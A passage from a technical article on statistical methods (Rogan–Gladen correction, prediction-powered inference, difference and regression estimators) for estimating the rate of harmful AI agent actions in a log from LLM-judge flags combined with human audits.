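Changing the false positive rate by 0.4 percentage points moves the corrected harm rate by about half a point, while changing the sensitivity by ten points moves it by less than 0.2 points. For small errors, a mistake in the false positive rate shifts the corrected rate about 99 times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity, because the log contains 99 harmless actions for every harmful one. If the assumed false positive rate exceeds the flag rate, the corrected harm rate is negative.

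### False alarms when harm is rare

Dobi and colleagues calculate how false alarms would affect Pinterest's measurements, in which a language model labels the sampled items. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate is about 0.2%, twice the true one, even when the labeler catches every violation. If it catches only 90% of them, the measured rate is still 90% too high. These error rates are assumed, and Pinterest keeps its actual ones confidential.

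Missed violations lower the measured rate by at most the share missed. False alarms can raise it to many times the true rate, so labeling errors usually make rare harms look more common than they are. When a measured rate suddenly rises, Pinterest has the model label the same items again and sends the items that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the increase as real.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. In the invented log, the false positive rate is 61% of the flag rate, so the correction would be necessary.

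*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how high a judge's likelihood ratio must be for its flags to be mostly right. The likelihood ratio, s/f, is the chance of flagging a harmful case divided by the chance of flagging a harmless one. At a base rate of 1%, it must be at least 99 for half of all flags to be correct. The judge in the invented log has a ratio of 66, so only 40% of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, the required ratio would be 999.

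Pollanen estimates that tools for predicting whether defendants will be arrested for violence before trial have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. He also proves that rescaling a tool's scores without changing their order can't improve the ratio at the corresponding cutoff. Likewise, recalibrating an automated judge makes its probabilities more accurate but leaves the same actions above the cutoff, including all the false alarms.

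### Estimating the error rates from 1,000 reviews

Suppose the team draws a simple random audit of n actions and uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. Because the judge has scored the entire log, the team knows the flag rate exactly. The variance formula that Chen and colleagues give then reduces to

variance ≈ [R × s(1 − s) + (1 − R) × f(1 − f)] / [n × (s − f)²]

With 1,000 reviews, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. Counting the harmful actions in the same audit, without using the judge, gives a standard error of 0.31 points. The corrected estimate would need about 2,200 reviews to match that.

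The estimated false positive rate contributes 88% of the variance. In about a quarter of such audits, it is off by at least 0.4 percentage points, enough to turn a true harm rate of 1% into an estimate near 0.5% or 1.5%. In about 2% of audits, the corrected rate is zero or negative.

One audit shows why the correction does worse than a simple count. By chance, its sample contains 28 flagged actions instead of the expected 20. Reviewers label 11 of the 28 harmful, along with 2 of the 972 unflagged actions.

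| Method | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| Count the harmful actions: 13 of 1,000 | 1.30% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.33% |
| Weight flagged and unflagged actions by their known shares | 0.99% |

Reviewers found 17 false alarms among 987 harmless actions, so the estimated false positive rate is 1.72%. The correction subtracts this from the log's flag rate of 2%, leaving only about 0.28 percentage points.

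Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can also be written as

r = harm rate in the audit + (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the audit) / (s − f)

The audit's flag rate is 0.8 points above the log's. The correction divides this difference by 0.83, the estimated value of s − f, and so lowers the estimate by 0.97 points. Weighting by the known shares lowers it by only 0.31 points, because it multiplies the difference by about 0.39, the gap in this audit between the harmful rates of flagged and unflagged actions.

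The second term is zero when the weighted audit has the same flag rate as the log, as it always does in the stratified audit with 200 flagged and 800 unflagged reviews. Estimating the judge's error rates from that audit and applying the correction returns the original 1.045%. The correction is therefore mainly useful for logs that have no audit of their own.

### The cost of not knowing the error rates

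The same uncertainty matters when a team only needs to show that the harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that converts the limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flag rate, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 1.5% and the team accepts a 5% chance of wrongly approving an agent at that limit. With the invented judge, that limit corresponds to a flag rate of 2.40%. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, it could approve any agent with a flag rate below 2.32%, so this agent, whose flag rate is 2%, would pass. If the team instead estimated the error rates from 1,000 random reviews, and the estimates happened to equal the true rates, the cutoff would be 1.75% and the same agent would fail.

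Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap". They found it in every practical method they compared, including those that use the judge's verdicts in other ways. They also derive how good the judge must be for the test to be more likely to approve a safe system than a test using human labels alone. The judge in the invented log isn't good enough. With 1,000 reviews, the judge-based test requires an estimated harm rate about 0.82 points below the limit, compared with 0.63 points if reviewers count the harmful actions.

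### The argument for reusing error rates

A team could avoid most of this uncertainty by measuring the judge's error rates once on a very large labeled set and reusing them. Fiedler attributes the case for reuse to Lee and colleagues, who showed that the correction remains valid on a different set of outputs if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct.

Suppose harm in the invented log doubles to 2% next month, and the judge still flags 80.3% of harmful actions and 1.21% of harmless ones. The flag rate rises to 2.79%, and the correction with the old error rates returns exactly 2%. The imputation model from the previous month would estimate only 1.3%, because it would still apply the old rates of harm, 40% among flagged actions and 0.2% among unflagged ones. The rate among flagged actions is now 57%, because the judge's correct flags have doubled while its false alarms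 have stayed almost constant.

Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when harm becomes more common, even though the share of flags that are correct changes. This is a good reason to reuse error rates when only the frequency of harm changes.

But the kind of harm may change too. After the software update described earlier, the judge's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 58%, so correcting with the old error rates would still give 0.996% instead of 1.388%.

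### How transported error rates cause bias

Using error rates measured on one set of actions to correct figures for another is called transport. Ameur and colleagues derive the bias it causes in large samples. Let s₀ and f₀ be the error rates from the calibration set, meaning the labeled actions on which the team measured the judge, and s and f the judge's actual error rates for the new agent. In the notation used here,

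bias = [R × (s − s₀) + (1 − R) × (f − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀)

For the software update, the first term in the brackets is 0.01388 × (0.576 − 0.803), and the second is almost zero. Dividing their sum by 0.791 gives a bias of −0.39 percentage points, which accounts for the whole gap between 1.388% and 0.996%.

When harm is rare, a small change in the judge's false positive rate can bias the corrected rate as much as a much larger change in sensitivity. Suppose the true harm rate is still 0.996%, but another agent writes in a style that raises the false positive rate from 1.21% to 1.6%. The corrected rate is then 1.48%, about half a percentage point too high. Sensitivity would have to change by 39 percentage points to cause the same amount of bias.

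A judge's error rates can differ between agents even if nothing in its input identifies the agent. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the harm in short sessions and 40% in long ones, with a false positive rate of 1.2% in both. One agent does 80% of its harm in short sessions, so the judge's overall sensitivity for it is 80%. Another does 80% of its harm in long sessions, so the sensitivity for it is 50%. If the second agent's true harm rate is 1%, correcting its flag rate with the first agent's error rates gives an estimate of 0.62%.

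Some evidence suggests that judges get worse on long sessions. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labeled runs by agents that browse the web. In the shortest third of runs, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful ones. Among long runs, which included those cut off at a limit, they recognized only 18% to 48%. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis and note that it doesn't prove that length itself caused the decline.

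Asking the judge several times doesn't reliably help. If repeated verdicts were independent, taking the majority of three would raise sensitivity from 90% to 97% in short sessions but lower it from 40% to 35% in long ones, because the judge misses most errors in long sessions. In the example above, the second agent's corrected rate would fall further, to 0.56%, even though voting removes most of the false alarms.

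### The four-agent test

Ameur and colleagues tested transport by estimating the success rates of four agents on a semi-synthetic benchmark. They gave the transported correction the exact error rates for the calibration population, so any remaining bias came from applying those rates to the wrong agents.

| Method | Largest bias of any agent (points) | Mean absolute error (points) | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
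|---|---|---|---|
| Transported correction | 24.5 | 16.8 | 1.6% |
| Same audit probability for every run | below 0.3 | 2.3 | 93.9% |
| Higher audit probability for uncertain runs | below 0.3 | 2.1 | 95.0% |

The transported correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The two audited methods combine a model's predictions with random reviews of the new agent's own runs, so they don't need the judge's error rates to transfer.

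Because the benchmark is semi-synthetic, it shows how badly transport can fail, but not how often it fails by this much with real agents. Ameur and colleagues say they still need to test on real agent data with live judges. The bias would also differ in size for rare harm, because errors in sensitivity matter much more when the outcome being measured is common, as success is here.

When the correction used the true error rates for each type of run, its mean absolute error fell to 1.8 points, with 93.9% coverage. But it is hard to estimate the error rates for every type. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 types by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, the types with at least five successes and five failures in the calibration set made up only 21% of the new agent's runs on average. With 4,800 labels, they made up 80%, but the correction's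 mean absolute error was still 7.7 points. Randomly auditing 12% of the new agent's runs reduced the error to about 2 points.

This approach is even less practical when harm is rare. Five harmful examples of each of 48 types would be 240 harmful actions, and a random audit of the invented log would need about 24,000 reviews to find that many.

### Comparing two models with one set of error rates

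Teams often want to know which of two models is better but may have labels for only one. Fiedler studied this case using the index J, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. J equals s − f, the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, and 0.79 for the invented judge.

When the correction uses the same error rates for two models, it divides the difference between their judged scores by J. If the judge's error rates actually differ between the models, the part of the difference this causes is also divided by J, so the bias grows as 1/J. A one-point mismatch in the judged scores becomes a bias of 1.3 points when J is 0.79 and 5 points when J is 0.2. The part of the variance that comes from the judged scores grows faster, as 1/J².

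In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. The judge had a J of 0.3 for the weaker model and a higher J for the stronger one. Once the two J values differed by 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected scores.

Fiedler also compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two larger models judged whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct choice, without seeing the choice itself. To imitate a team with labels for only its existing model, Fiedler estimated the error rates from Qwen's answers and used them for both. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

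| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology (points) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The uncorrected scores already favored the wrong model, and sharing the error rates made the mistake larger. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also accepted 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers. Gemma's overall acceptance rate was 69.9%, so the correction with Qwen's error rates gave

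(0.699 − 0.605) / (0.988 − 0.605) ≈ 25%

Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals became too wide to be useful because the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09. Estimators that combine each model's own labels with the judge's verdicts correctly put Gemma ahead, although they estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

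Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before sharing error rates. In biology, the difference in J was clearly not zero, so this check would have revealed the problem. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie, although Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. The check also requires labels for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

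When harm is rare, J is a poor way to detect a change in the judge's error rates. If the false positive rate in the invented log rises from 0.8% to 1.6%, J falls only from 0.795 to 0.787, but a correction that assumes the wrong one of those two rates will be off by about one percentage point, which is as large as the harm rate. J is also hard to estimate precisely, because most of its uncertainty comes from sensitivity, which a random audit of 1,000 actions estimates from only about ten harmful ones. A team that plans to reuse error rates should therefore compare the false positive rates directly.

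### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

A team that doesn't know the judge's exact error rates may still be confident about their range. Suppose the team in our invented example believes the judge's false positive rate is between 1.1% and 1.3% and its sensitivity is between 70% and 90%. The correction then gives a harm rate between 0.79% and 1.31%. If the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.6%, with the same range for sensitivity, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.45% to 1.73%.

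Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine limits like these with labeled data. They use maximum likelihood to find the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain all the human labels and judge verdicts together, considering only error rates within the limits.

Even without limits on the error rates, maximum likelihood uses more information than the Rogan–Gladen correction because it also includes the number of failures reviewers found. For 1,000 random reviews of the invented log, its large-sample standard error would be about 0.26 points, compared with 0.46 for Rogan–Gladen. The limits are meant to help when there are so few labels that the estimated error rates could otherwise be implausible.

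Shen and colleagues mostly derived their limits from the labeled data, using 75% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) for the judge's two error rates. They tested the method on toxic online comments and unsafe responses from a language model. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that didn't divide the data into strata. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

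These improvements are useful but modest, and they rely on the limits being roughly right. Shen and colleagues show that if a team fixes the error rates at wrong values, the resulting bias remains no matter how many labels it collects. Under their large-sample formulas, fixing both error rates in the invented log with 1,000 random reviews would reduce mean squared error only if the assumed false positive rate were within about 0.2 points of the true one, even if the assumed sensitivity were correct. With 10,000 reviews, it would have to be within about 0.07 points. The formulas cover only fixed values, so they don't guarantee the performance of limits estimated from the same labels.

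Limits on the judge's error rates from an earlier project can also be wrong for a new agent. If the judge's false positive rate on the new agent is 1.6% but the team still assumes 1.1% to 1.3%, the estimated range for the harm rate becomes 1.22% to 1.86%, which excludes the true rate of 0.996%.

If the calibration set contains no examples of some kinds of run, the most cautious approach is to assume nothing about them. Ameur and colleagues give an example in which 20% of an agent's runs are of kinds the calibration set doesn't cover. Successful runs of the covered kinds make up 44.5% of all runs, so the overall success rate must be between 44.5% and 64.5%, depending on how many of the uncovered runs succeeded. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates from short runs to all the others gives 43.1%, which is below the lowest possible value.

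Several different judges can narrow such a range without human labels, but only under another assumption. Ameur and colleagues prove that three judges are enough to recover the success rate if each is better than chance and their errors are independent for runs of the same kind and outcome. Two judges generally aren't enough. Judges that share an underlying model are likely to make the same mistakes, and we can't tell how strongly the three judges' errors are related from their verdicts alone. In simulations, making the errors more strongly related raised the mean absolute error of the estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With a random human audit of 10% of runs, the mean absolute error stayed below 1 point.

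## Combining predictions with audit corrections

If a team audits a random sample of the log, it can use a model's predictions without having to trust them. The team predicts an outcome for every action, measures the prediction errors on the audited actions, and corrects the predicted total accordingly. If p_i is the prediction for action i, the estimated harm rate is

r = (1/N) × [Σ p_i over all actions + Σ (y_i − p_i) / π_i over audited actions]

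This is the difference estimator, Valliant's model-assisted total divided by the number of actions. The first sum is pure imputation. The second corrects it, dividing each prediction error by the audit probability.

The predictions can be as crude as the judge's flags, with 1 for a flagged action and 0 for an unflagged one. In the audit of 200 flagged and 800 unflagged actions from the invented log, reviewers found 120 false alarms and 2 harmful actions that the judge missed. A false alarm is an error of −1 and stands for 10 actions, while a miss is an error of +1 and stands for 122.5. The estimated number of harmful actions is

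2,000 − 120 × 10 + 2 × 122.5 = 1,045

Weighting without predictions gave the same number because every action in a stratum has the same flag, so the flags cancel out. The correction needs the weights, because an analyst who averaged the 1,000 errors without them would subtract 11.8 percentage points from a flag rate of 2% and report a harm rate of −9.8%.

### Why the model's bias disappears

The proof is the one for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, applied to prediction errors instead of outcomes. If the predictions are fixed before the audit, then

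E(Σ A_i (y_i − p_i) / π_i) = Σ π_i × (y_i − p_i) / π_i = Σ y_i − Σ p_i

Adding Σ p_i gives Σ y_i, the true number of harmful actions. The predictions cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate they are.

The correction can be applied to the software update described earlier, where the old model estimated a rate of 0.996% and the true rate was 1.388%. Suppose reviewers check 200 flagged actions and find 80 harmful, as the model predicted. They also check 800 unflagged actions and find 5 harmful, where the model predicted 1.6. The 3.4 extra harmful actions scale up to about 416 in the full log, which raises the estimate to 1.41%.

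The difference estimator can be unbiased but imprecise. If a judge flagged half of all actions by tossing a coin, the estimator would still be right on average, but with 1,000 random reviews its standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. Counting the harmful actions in those reviews and ignoring the judge would give one of 0.31 points.

The same version of the judge must also score both the audited and the unreviewed actions. Mozer (2026) warns in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that providers often update language models without notice. If the old version flagged 2% of the log and the new version would flag 2.4%, rescoring only the audited actions with the new version would make the estimate 0.4 percentage points too low on average.

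### How flags can reduce precision

For a simple random audit, Mozer gives the variance of the difference estimator as

variance = (1 − n/N) × S_e² / n

where S_e² is the variance of the prediction errors across the log. This is the formula for a simple random audit with errors in place of outcomes, so predictions help only if the errors vary less than the outcomes do.

The judge's flags in the invented log fail this test because they are wrong for 1,396 actions (1,200 false alarms and 196 misses), while only 996 actions are harmful. With 1,000 random reviews, using the flags raises the standard error from 0.31 to 0.37 percentage points. The team would need about 1,400 reviews with the flags to match the precision of 1,000 reviews without them.

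If harm is rare and every action in a group receives the same predicted probability of harm, p, the prediction reduces the variance of the estimate when the group's true harm rate is more than about p/2. A flag is a prediction of 100%, so it helps only if more than half of the flagged actions are harmful. Here, 40% are harmful, so using the flag as a prediction does not reduce the variance.

### Choosing the weight

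The remedy is to give the flags less weight. With λ as the weight, the estimate for a simple random audit is

r = harm rate in the audit + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the audit)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two flag rates are equal on average. The variance is

(1/n − 1/N) × [S_y² − 2λ × Cov(y, f) + λ² × S_f²]

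where f is the flag, S_y² and S_f² are the variances of outcomes and flags, and Cov(y, f) is their covariance. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = Cov(y, f) / S_f²

This weight is the slope from a regression of outcomes on flags, so survey statisticians call the result the generalized regression estimator. For a yes-or-no judge, the slope equals the harm rate among flagged actions minus the rate among unflagged ones. In the invented log, the slope is 40% − 0.2%, or about 0.40, and using it lowers the standard error to 0.26 points. Replacing each flag with a calibrated probability (40% for flagged actions, 0.2% for unflagged ones) and using a weight of 1 would give the same estimate.

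The earlier random audit that happened to include 28 flagged actions instead of 20 shows what the weight does.

| Method | Weight in this audit | Estimate from this audit | Standard error over repeated audits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count harmful actions only | 0 | 1.30% | 0.31 |
| Regression estimator | 0.39 | 0.99% | 0.26 |
| Difference estimator with flags | 1 | 0.50% | 0.37 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.21 | 0.33% | 0.46 |

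All four methods use the same labels and flags, and differ only in how far they lower the estimate for the eight extra flagged actions. On average, an audit with eight extra flagged actions contains about three extra harmful ones, so subtracting three is about right and subtracting eight is far too much. The weight doesn't need to be exact, since any weight between 0 and 0.8 is better than ignoring the judge.

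The analyst has to estimate the best weight from the audit, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the audit grows. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) tested this tuned weight on normally distributed outcomes, using predictions equal to the outcomes plus random noise. When the noise was as variable as the outcomes, the tuned intervals were clearly narrower than those from a weight of 1 or from labels alone. By the variance formula, they should be about 29% narrower than either. With very accurate predictions, tuning made almost no difference. With very noisy predictions, the tuned method performed much like using labels alone, while a weight of 1 did far worse.

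### Two names for the same estimators

Machine-learning researchers call these methods prediction-powered inference, or PPI. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes the approach for scientists who have many model predictions but few trusted measurements, and calls the average prediction error the "rectifier". PPI++ adds the weight λ.

Mozer compares the formulas and shows that, for estimating a mean, PPI is identical to the difference estimator that Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ has the same formula as the generalized regression estimator, with λ in place of the regression slope. PPI is designed to remain valid whatever the quality of the predictions, which is what survey statisticians mean by model-assisted estimation.

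Mozer argues that work on PPI doesn't fully acknowledge these origins. The original paper does say its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator, but the PPI++ paper describes survey methods as limited to simple quantities and not using machine learning. That description was already out of date, because survey statisticians had published estimators assisted by regression trees in 2019 and by random forests in 2023.

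PPI adds to survey statistics by extending the correction to medians, other quantiles and the coefficients of logistic regressions, by making λ an explicit choice, and by coming with convenient software. PPI users can in turn draw on survey statistics for its theory of which actions to label and for routine checks, such as whether prediction errors differ between groups.

The two traditions also differ in what they treat as random. PPI usually treats the labeled and unlabeled data as separate samples from the same process, so its variance for a mean has two parts:

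variance = σ_e²/n + σ_f²/N

Here σ_e² is the variance of the prediction errors, σ_f² the variance of the predictions, and N the number of unlabeled cases. The second part disappears for the harm rate of an existing log, because the judge has scored every action, so the average prediction is known exactly. The second part matters when scoring every action is too expensive. If the judge scored only a random 2,000 actions and reviewers checked 1,000 of them, the tuned standard error would be 0.29 points instead of 0.26. Scoring 10,000 actions would reduce it to 0.26.

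### How many labels the predictions save

Substituting the best weight into the variance formula gives

variance = (1 − n/N) × S_y² × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The variance falls by the share ρ², so the team can reach the same precision with that share fewer labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose this as a rule of thumb for planning studies. In the invented log, ρ² is about 0.31, so 685 random reviews with the tuned flags are as precise as 1,000 without them.

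A team can calculate ρ² before the audit from a guess at the harm rate R and the judge's error rates. With flag rate q, sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

ρ² = R(1 − R) × (s − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

The same judge saves far fewer labels when harm is rarer:

| True harm rate | Share of flags that are correct | Best weight | Share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 0.86 | 68% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.40 | 31% |
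| 0.1% | 6% | 0.06 | 5% |

Chen, Guo and Li found the same pattern in skin-cancer images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. They planned a study to detect a change of one percentage point in that rate, with 10,000 unlabeled images available. Without predictions, they needed 1,334 confirmed diagnoses. Their best model ranked a random melanoma above a random other image 83% of the time, but using it only reduced the number to 1,296. With a model based on patient information, which ranked such pairs correctly only 72% of the time, they needed 1,299. A model that ranks cases well may therefore save few diagnoses, because when an outcome is rare, even the highest-ranked cases may be mostly negative.

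Predictions reduced labeling more where outcomes were common or easy to predict. For average blood pressure, models with a ρ² of 0.22 to 0.26 reduced the number of labeled patients needed from 187 to between 142 and 149. For the difference in share between two types of pancreatic cell, a single gene predicted the type with a ρ² of 0.97, but the number of labels needed fell only from 785 to 325. The rule of thumb would give about 24, but it assumes far more unlabeled cases than labeled ones, and this plan had only 500 unlabeled cells. In simulations with 50 labels, most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 20 unlabeled cases per label.

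Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers it too poor below 0.2. The invented judge's ρ² is between these thresholds, but if the judge has already scored the log and each review takes ten minutes, using it saves 315 reviews, or over 50 hours of work. A fixed cutoff makes more sense when a team still has to build the judge or has very few labels.

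A more detailed score can save more labels. Suppose the judge could divide its 2,000 flags into 1,000 confident ones, of which 70% are harmful, and 1,000 doubtful ones, of which 10% are. Using each group's harm rate as its prediction would raise the share of labels saved from 31% to 50%. Scoring unflagged actions 0, doubtful flags 1 and confident flags 2, then applying a single weight, would save only 45%, because the harm rate doesn't rise in equal steps. Chen and colleagues compared several estimators for language-model judges and found a similar loss when true quality rose unevenly with the judge's rating. All the corrected methods kept roughly the right coverage, but estimating the average outcome separately for each rating gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line.

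When harm is rare, the judge's flags are more useful for choosing which actions to review than for adjusting the estimate afterward. Adjusting a random audit with the flags saves 31% of the labels, while using them to set the optimal split of reviews between flagged and unflagged actions saves about 70%. After such a split, the same flags can't improve the estimate further, as the cancellation in the 200/800 audit shows. Predictions then help only if they distinguish between actions within a stratum, which matters most among the unflagged actions.

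### Why the regression estimator beats Rogan–Gladen

Fiedler's version of the Rogan–Gladen correction has the same form as the regression estimator, but its weight is 1/(s − f). For the invented judge, this weight averages 1.26, about three times the best weight.

Chen and colleagues show that, in large samples, the regression estimator is at least as precise as the difference estimator, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. This is because the variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at the best weight. For a yes-or-no judge, the best weight is a difference between two harm rates, so it can't exceed 1. The Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/(s − f), is at least 1 for a judge that is better than chance, so it is at least as far from the best weight as the difference estimator's weight of 1.

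The gap is largest for poor judges. When sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen weight is 5, and in simulations by Chen and colleagues the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the regression estimator's. They also proved that, for yes-or-no labels and verdicts in a random audit, no well-behaved estimator using the same data is more precise in large samples than the tuned one, which maximum likelihood only matches.

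### Unequal audit probabilities and double robustness

Biostatisticians studying missing data derived the difference estimator too. They call it augmented inverse-probability weighting because they start from Horvitz–Thompson weights and add predictions to reduce the variance. Chen and colleagues give the version for audits in which the chance of review depends on the judge's verdict and other recorded information. Each prediction should be the probability of harm given all that information, and the estimator divides each prediction error by that action's audit probability.

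If actions are selected for audit independently, each action, audited or not, contributes (y_i − p_i)² × (1 − π_i)/π_i to the variance of the estimated total. A harmful unflagged action with an audit probability of 0.82% contributes about 121 if the model predicts 0%, but only about 30 if it predicts 50%. Predicting 50% also raises the contribution of each harmless unflagged action from 0 to about 30, so it reduces the variance only if more than a quarter of the unflagged actions given that prediction are harmful.

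The method is also known for being doubly robust. It works in large samples if either the audit probabilities or the predictions are right. Suppose the analyst uses an assumed probability a_i instead of the true π_i. The bias is then

bias = (1/N) × Σ (π_i/a_i − 1) × (y_i − p_i)

Each term multiplies an error in the assumed review probabilities by an error in the predictions. If all the assumed probabilities are right, every term is zero. The terms also average to zero if the predictions are right on average among actions with the same recorded information and that information determines the chance of review.

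Multiplying the prediction error by the error in the assumed review rate can make it larger. Suppose the predicted error rate is one percentage point too low for a tenth of the logged actions. Imputation alone would underestimate the overall rate by 0.1 points. If users' complaints led to reviews of 4% of those actions, but the analyst assumes 1%, the correction is four times too large. It adds 0.4 points instead of 0.1, so the combined estimate is 0.3 points too high.

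In *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007), Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer simulated missing data in which the model for the outcomes and the model for who responded were both moderately wrong. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing values by regression alone. Weighted methods were especially unreliable when some estimated response probabilities were very small.

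A random audit avoids the problem because the team sets the audit probabilities itself, so it doesn't need a second model in case the first is wrong. The problem returns when some sampled actions have no verdict, because the analyst must then estimate the chance that reviewers could reach one. It also returns when harm itself affects which actions are reviewed, as it can when user complaints prompt reviews. In that case, even predictions that are right on average for each group of similar actions won't remove the bias.

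### When the model learns from the audited labels

The proof that the model's bias disappears assumes that the predictions don't depend on the audit. Many teams will want to train or adjust their model on the audited labels, because they have no others. Doing so makes the model's errors smaller on the audited actions than on the rest.

In the extreme case, a flexible model memorizes all 1,000 audited labels. It makes no errors on the audited actions, so the correction and the estimated standard error are both zero. If nothing it learned applies to other actions, it might predict no harm among the remaining 99,000. The team would then report about 10 harmful actions in 100,000, a hundredth of the true rate, with no apparent uncertainty.

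Such a collapse is unlikely with a simple model. A model with one harm rate for flagged actions and another for unflagged ones also has a correction of zero, but its estimate is still sound. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (Riaño, 2026) describes the usual problem with flexible models as overstated precision. Studies of random forests found that errors on the training data understate errors elsewhere, and that intervals based on training errors are too narrow. Research on forest inventories also found bias in the estimates themselves.

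Cross-fitting prevents the model from being tested on its own training data:

1. Before the audit, divide the whole log at random into five groups.
2. Draw a separate random sample for review in each group.
3. For each group, train a model on the audited actions in the other four and use it to predict every action in the group.
4. Apply the difference estimator to these predictions.

Each group's predictions are independent of which of its own actions reviewers checked, so the proof applies within each group. Every label still helps train the models for the other four groups and correct the predictions for its own.

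Holding back some labels only for training is simpler but leaves fewer for the correction. If the team used 300 of its 1,000 random reviews to build a model as good as the tuned flags and the other 700 to correct it, the standard error would be 0.31 points, no better than ignoring the judge. Cross-fitting is also limited by the number of labels. With about 10 harmful actions in the audit, each model trains on about eight of them, which is too few for anything but a very simple model.

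If training is expensive, a team may train only one model, on a random part of the audit. The estimate then depends on which actions fell into that part, but the usual variance formulas leave out this source of variation. Riaño derives the missing variance component and two ways to estimate it. In simulations, including it recovered much of the lost coverage, and the remaining shortfall came from bias in the estimate.

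### Comparing two agents

A correction that is accurate for a whole log can still bias comparisons within it. Suppose two agents take equally many actions and both have a harm rate of 1%, but the judge flags 2.0% of the first agent's actions and 2.4% of the second's because of how the second agent writes. On average, the judge overstates the harm rate by 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from each agent's flag rate gives 0.8% and 1.2%, so the second agent appears to cause harm 50% more often.

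Mozer shows that this bias equals the difference between the average prediction errors in the two groups, and that collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. The solution is to estimate a separate correction for each agent. This is standard practice in survey statistics, but Mozer finds that work on PPI rarely recommends it. Each correction then uses fewer labels, so comparing the agents requires a larger audit than estimating the overall rate.

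If both agents attempt the same tasks, the analyst can correct the difference between their scores on each task. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for machine-translation systems. The share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores. A judge whose scores track task difficulty may correlate well with each agent's results and still reveal little about which agent is better. A judge that consistently scores the worse output higher can still save labels, because its weight becomes negative.

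### Coverage with few labels

The usual intervals for combined estimators rely on a normal approximation, which requires enough labels. A modest number is often enough when the outcome is reasonably common. Chen and colleagues simulated outcomes with rates from 10% to 90% and used 20, 100 or 200 labels. Nominal 90% intervals from the corrected estimators generally had coverage close to 90%, although Rogan–Gladen intervals were often too wide.

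They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from two language models, using about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison and repeating each test with 1,000 random divisions of the data:

| Method | Coverage of nominal 90% intervals | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | as low as 0% | not comparable |
| Regression estimator (PPI++) | close to 90% | 27–30 |
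| Difference estimator (PPI) | slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |

Even the narrowest of these intervals could rarely show which model people preferred, because the true shares were between 45% and 52%.

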